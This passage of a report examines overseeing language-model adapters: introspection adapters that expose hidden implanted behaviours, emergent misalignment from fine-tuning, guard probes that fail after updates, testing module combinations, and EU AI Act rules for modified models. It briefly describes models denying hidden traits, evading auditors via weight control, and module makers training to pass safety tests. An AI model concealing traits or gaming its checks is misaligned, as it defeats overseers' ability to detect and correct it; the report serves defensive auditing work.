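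The adapter's small size alone is weak evidence that the information in its reports comes from the model's weights. Stronger evidence is that the same adapter gives correct reports on models it has never trained with. It can't contain information about a new model's particular behaviour, so that information has to come from the new model's weights. The adapter could still have taught the model how to put that information into words. Shenoy and colleagues leave open whether this counts as introspection in the strict sense, which would require access to facts about the model that its training data doesn't reveal.

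### False reports and missed traits

False reports are the most serious weakness. The adapter often describes a behaviour from training in models that have none of those behaviours, especially in the unmodified base model. The choice of training examples also affects the reports. Including models with harmless roles lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 percent, possibly because the adapter became biased towards reporting harmless behaviour. A more specific question may help. After extra training on yes-or-no questions, an adapter was over 90 percent accurate at saying whether a model had a given behaviour.

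The adapter learns to report what distinguishes one copy from another, so a trait that all the copies share could go unnoticed. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as new base models and trained an adapter for each without labelling the hidden trait. These adapters reported the traits in 8 and 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the traits were added after the adapter's training. Both models had always denied the traits without an adapter, so the adapters still helped, but a developer could easily miss a problem that was present from the start.

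An adapter works for only one base model, and preparing it requires fine-tuning many copies of that model. The full set of 682 behaviours was probably unnecessary, since using 60 percent fewer kept most of the accuracy on familiar categories and all of it on AuditBench. But a developer who releases a new base model still has to repeat the whole process. Someone who controls a model's weights can also evade this kind of auditor.

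### Changes nobody intended

In all these experiments, someone had implanted the behaviour on purpose. Many harmful changes are side effects, as in emergent misalignment, so no one can write the correct description in advance. To study this case, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, August 2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face. Other people had made most of them for purposes unrelated to safety research.

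Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They labeled a category riskier if the fine-tuned model's average score was at least 0.08 higher than its base model's, and safer if it was at least 0.08 lower. The introspection adapter then learned to state these changes in words.

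Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter's design. In a standard introspection adapter, a layer with frozen matrix W₀ and input x computes

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

where Δh is the contribution of the earlier fine-tuning. The trained part, BAx, receives only the layer's input and can't process Δh directly. The new design, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), takes the two contributions as separate inputs:

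h = W₀x + B[A₁ LN(W₀x); A₂ LN(Δh)]

LN is layer normalisation, and the semicolon joins the two results into one vector. Training adjusts B, A₁, A₂ and the normalisation values. Feeding the sum of the two contributions into both branches, instead of keeping them separate, nearly halved performance on the hardest test.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the question of whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The probe is a classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. None of the test models had appeared in training.

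| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in training | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, asked directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

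The standard adapter does better than always giving the most common answer only for Qwen on familiar categories. DAIA does better in every column, but by less than a point for Gemma on new categories. Its lead there is also misleading, because on macro-F1, which gives the three answers equal weight, it scored 26.3 and the standard adapter 36.7, so DAIA was relying more on the common answers. The test set held only about a tenth of the 213 models, split between the two families, so a few unusual models could have affected any of these numbers.

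The probe averaged 54.1 across all accuracy and F1 scores, and DAIA averaged 52.3, on models seen in training but with new categories. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification alone doesn't show a clear practical advantage for introspection adapters. But an adapter can describe a change in behavior in text, whereas a probe can only choose between fixed labels. For example, an adapter can report that a model still refuses direct requests for malware but now gives more technical detail after a disclaimer.

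They tested such reports by comparing them with reference reports. Another model had written ten of these for each model and category, after reading the answers given before and after fine-tuning. Reports produced with either kind of adapter described the changes much better than the fine-tuned models did when asked directly, and DAIA's were the best in every comparison. The reports were less accurate for categories that had not appeared in training.

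## Overseeing models that are easy to adapt

Yoshida and colleagues studied 213 adapters, most of which other people had already made and published. An adapter may take up only a few megabytes and cost a few dollars to train, so developers, hosts, evaluators and regulators have to expect many of them, often from people they have never dealt with.

Keeping adapters and other modules separate from the frozen model makes some oversight easier. A host can withdraw a faulty module without touching the base model or other customers' modules, and can compare outputs with and without the module. Suppose a customer-service model tells someone to ignore a gas leak. An investigator can run the same request a hundred times with the module and a hundred times without it. If the bad advice appears 30 times with the module and never without it, the module is almost certainly responsible. If it appears equally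 often in both cases, the fault is probably in the base model or the prompt. If the operator had trained the task and the safety behaviour into the same weights, the investigator could not switch off one and keep the other.

### Guards that share the main model's weights

A guard model checks prompts or answers for harmful content. It is often a separate language model, which may not fit on a phone alongside the main one. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the guard from the main model, adding LoRA adapters that turn its language features into a judgement about harm. The model uses the adapters only to check text, not to write answers, so the guard can't make the answers worse. Elesedy and colleagues report that the guard adds 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing approaches, with no loss of accuracy. If the alternative were a separate guard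 of 7 billion parameters, this one would add 7 to 70 million.

This saves memory but not much computation. LoRA usually changes the model's keys and values, so a LoRA guard can't reuse those the main model has already computed and has to process the whole text again. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) avoids the second pass with a small side network that reads the main model's activations, using four of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B. In the experiments, the ordinary LoRA guards were also given a written question, such as whether the prompt was harmful. The side network was tested without it because the extra text would have changed the main model's computation.

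*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) describes a system that corrects harmful answers as well as detecting them. A router adapter sends harmful answers to one of several other adapters, which specialise in problems such as bias or toxicity. These adapters switch on partway through a text and reuse the keys and values already computed. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B would have to recompute about 1 GB of keys and values for each adapter in an 8,000-token conversation.

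A guard that reads the main model's activations can stop working properly when a new module changes them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested this with a small classifier called a probe. An operator sets the probe's threshold to allow a certain rate of false alarms, say one per 100 harmless prompts. The experimenters kept the probe fixed and trained LoRA updates for the main model. Updates trained on safety data harmed the probe's performance more than updates trained for equally long on general instructions. The experimenters suggest that safety training moves the activations of harmless prompts towards the region the probe treats as harmful, but they have not shown that this is the cause.

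The damage was greatest after 25 steps, the shortest run tried, although the experimenters had predicted that it would not shrink with longer training. One of the two safety datasets also contained some of the test prompts, but this overlap is unlikely to explain the result, because it grew from 55 prompts at 25 steps to 763 at 400 steps, while the damage was greatest at 25. A host therefore needs to retest a guard even after a short update. Alternatively, the host can run the guard on the unmodified base model, where new modules can't affect it, but this requires another pass through the text.

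### Testing combinations

An evaluation covers one combination of base model and modules, and good results for each module alone don't guarantee good results together. If a host lets customers combine modules freely, n modules give 2ⁿ combinations, including the base model alone. Ten modules give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Testing only pairs would still take 45 evaluations for ten modules and 190 for twenty. Additive vectors increase the number of cases further, because each can be applied at any strength.

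The simplest remedy is to load only tested combinations. If a host allows one task module at a time, always with the same guard, 50 task modules need 50 evaluations. Updating the base model or the guard means repeating all 50.

A hypernetwork can produce a new adapter for every document, so an evaluator can't list all the adapters in advance and can only test a sample. If 300 adapters generated from randomly chosen documents of one kind all pass, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for that kind is below about 1 percent. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of documents, or about documents chosen to cause a failure.

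Hosts may be able to screen some modules without running them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) covers adapters that make image models produce child sexual abuse material. Testing such an adapter by generating images would create the material the host wants to keep out. The proposed screen instead applies singular value decomposition to the adapter's weights and examines the strongest direction, which reflects the subject the adapter was trained on. It needs no prompts or images, and it can find subjects that the adapter draws only when given a trigger. The researchers recommend it as one layer of moderation and hope that law enforcement and safety teams will test it in more realistic conditions.

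A similar screen for language models could be harder to build, because bad advice can cover many subjects and Drake and Eberstadt found little overlap between the harmful directions of models trained on different datasets. For now, hosts of language models have to rely mainly on testing behaviour, perhaps using introspection adapters to help decide what to test.

### Instructions that nobody can read

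Many operators control a model with a system prompt, text that the model receives with every request. Anyone with access to the prompt can read its instructions, compare them with last month's version and notice a missing rule. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", meaning that a generator such as Doc-to-LoRA would turn them into adapter weights, freeing space in the context window.

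Internalising rules may also improve safety, because users might find them harder to override than written rules. The interventions that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained were harder to override, but they were trained on preferences rather than produced by a generator.

The drawback is that a reviewer can't read the adapter, which consists of millions of numbers. If the prompt contained 30 rules and the adapter reproduces 27 of them, the reviewer can't tell from the file which three are missing. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters recovered only part of the benefit of having a document in the prompt, so an incomplete copy is a realistic possibility.

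Operators can recover some of the lost transparency by keeping the text each adapter was generated from. A trained generator is fixed, so an auditor can rerun it on the same text and check that the resulting adapter matches the original, apart from rounding. Ordinary training is harder to reproduce, because small differences in software or data order can lead to different weights. A match proves where the adapter came from, but not that the model follows the rules in the text. To check that, the auditor needs at least one test per rule, run once with the text in the prompt and once with the adapter.

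Training very few parameters takes little compute, which also helps people who want to remove a model's safeguards. No host can control copies that run on someone else's computer.

### The European rule on modified models

Regulators have to decide when modifying a model makes someone new responsible for it. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

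The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also evaluate it and reduce the risks.

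Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission estimates training computation as

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about 794,000 times below the line.

LoRA takes about two thirds as much computation per token as full fine-tuning, and a contrastive vector takes a third, because it needs only forward passes. The table compares four ways of modifying the same model. The reinforcement learning row is for full fine-tuning and includes the computation used to generate the answers.

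| Modification | Operations | Times below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 320,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 19,000 |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 794,000 |
| LoRA, 10 million tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 million |
| Contrastive vector, 200 texts of 50 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 billion |

When the modifier fine-tunes the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, so applying the rule only requires comparing token counts. By the same formula, the original training used about 24 trillion tokens. Full fine-tuning would reach the threshold at about 8 trillion tokens, and LoRA at about 12 trillion.

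If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even the lower threshold is about 7,900 times the compute used for the fine-tuning run in the example.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the guidelines leave open whether successive modifications by the same company add up. This hardly matters for modules of this size, since a company would need 794,000 such runs to reach the threshold. It is also unclear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, because the customer supplies the data but the developer holds the weights. The Commission would decide this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important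 factor.

A small modification could in principle still make someone a provider, because the amount of computation used is only an indication of significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this, describing modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. Neither text is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

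### What changed in 2026

In late August 2026, the European Commission's website still offered the July 2025 guidelines, but enforcement had changed. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

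Another part of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products that may contain a general-purpose model. When someone modifies one of these systems, the purpose matters more than the computation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who modifies a system may become its provider if the change makes it high-risk. A small adapter that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could have this effect. However, the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

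### Counting computation or measuring behaviour

The main argument for a compute threshold is convenience. A company can estimate how much computation it will use before it starts training, without choosing any tests, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike. Because computation grows with the amount of training data, the threshold suits the duties on copyright and data summaries fairly well. If every adapter made its author a provider, the AI Office would have to supervise very many hobbyists and small firms. The Commission acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. It expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

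The number is harder to check than to estimate, because nobody can tell from a finished adapter file how many tokens it was trained on. A regulator therefore depends on the modifier's records. *Training compute thresholds*, another study for the AI Act, discusses these measurement and verification problems.

A more serious objection is that computation is a poor guide to how much a small module changes behaviour. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. But the effects of small modifications can be hard to foresee too, since a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) know of no technique that would let a provider predict how far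 a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing for the Commission's research centre, propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models in one of two ways. The first compares capability profiles, which show how well each model does on different kinds of task. The second compares individual answers, which can reveal changes that the profiles don't show. For example, two models that each get 80 of 100 questions right could still give different answers to 40 of them.

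The size of a change doesn't show whether it matters. A vector that makes a model talk like a pirate alters nearly every sentence and is probably harmless. An adapter that weakens refusals may alter only one answer in a thousand, but that answer could be instructions for a cyberattack. Results also depend on the benchmark. Tang and colleagues found that three safety tests gave conflicting results for the same models. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a threshold, because they consider setting one a legal and political decision.

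They also suggest proxies that are easier to measure, such as the fine-tuning method or the amount of data, once experiments have shown which ones predict changes in behaviour. These proxies will probably need to include what the data contains, because LoRA and full fine-tuning spread harm about equally when the training data is bad medical advice but very unequally when it is insecure code.

For small modules, behaviour is the better basis for safety rules, provided the tests measure particular harms rather than any change in behaviour. The two approaches can also be combined. The compute threshold could still determine who must provide full documentation, while hosts run a short, fixed set of tests on every module before distributing it, which might cover refusals, honesty and dangerous abilities. Module makers would learn the tests and could train for them, so hosts would need to keep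 some questions secret and replace them regularly.

### The records a host would need

These guidelines normally don't require a modifier below the compute threshold to document anything, so a host that wants to trace a problem to its source has to collect the information itself before it accepts a module.

| Record | What to write down | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | fingerprint of the weights, number format, system prompt | repeating a test on exactly the same model |
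| Module | fingerprint, type, layers, rank or strength, author | finding and withdrawing every copy |
| Training data | source, number of tokens, training method, reward if any | choosing tests, estimating computation |
| Tests run | full combination tested, date, scores, raw answers | knowing which combinations are covered |
| Who may load it | people and services, permitted combinations, who can withdraw it | keeping untested combinations out of use |

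A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight gives a different code, so two parties can confirm they are using the same file without exchanging it. For a module from a hypernetwork, the host should also keep the source text and the fingerprint of the generator. If an operator merges a module into the base model, the host needs to keep the separate file as well, because no one can tell from the merged weights alone what came from the base model and what came from the module.

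The entry for training data will often be the weakest, because authors may not know or may not want to reveal what they used. A host can still accept such a module but should test it more widely, because the host can't focus its tests on topics close to the training data.

Permission to load a module should be separate from permission to upload one. Otherwise an author can replace a tested file with an untested one under the same name. The server can prevent this by checking the fingerprint against the list of tested combinations each time it loads a module, and refusing to run anything not listed.

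The host also has to log which combination of base model, task module, guard and system prompt produced each answer. Storing a 32-byte fingerprint for each of the four takes 128 bytes per request, or 128 MB for a million requests. If the host later discovers that a module is faulty, it can use the log to find all the answers produced with it and warn the people who received them.
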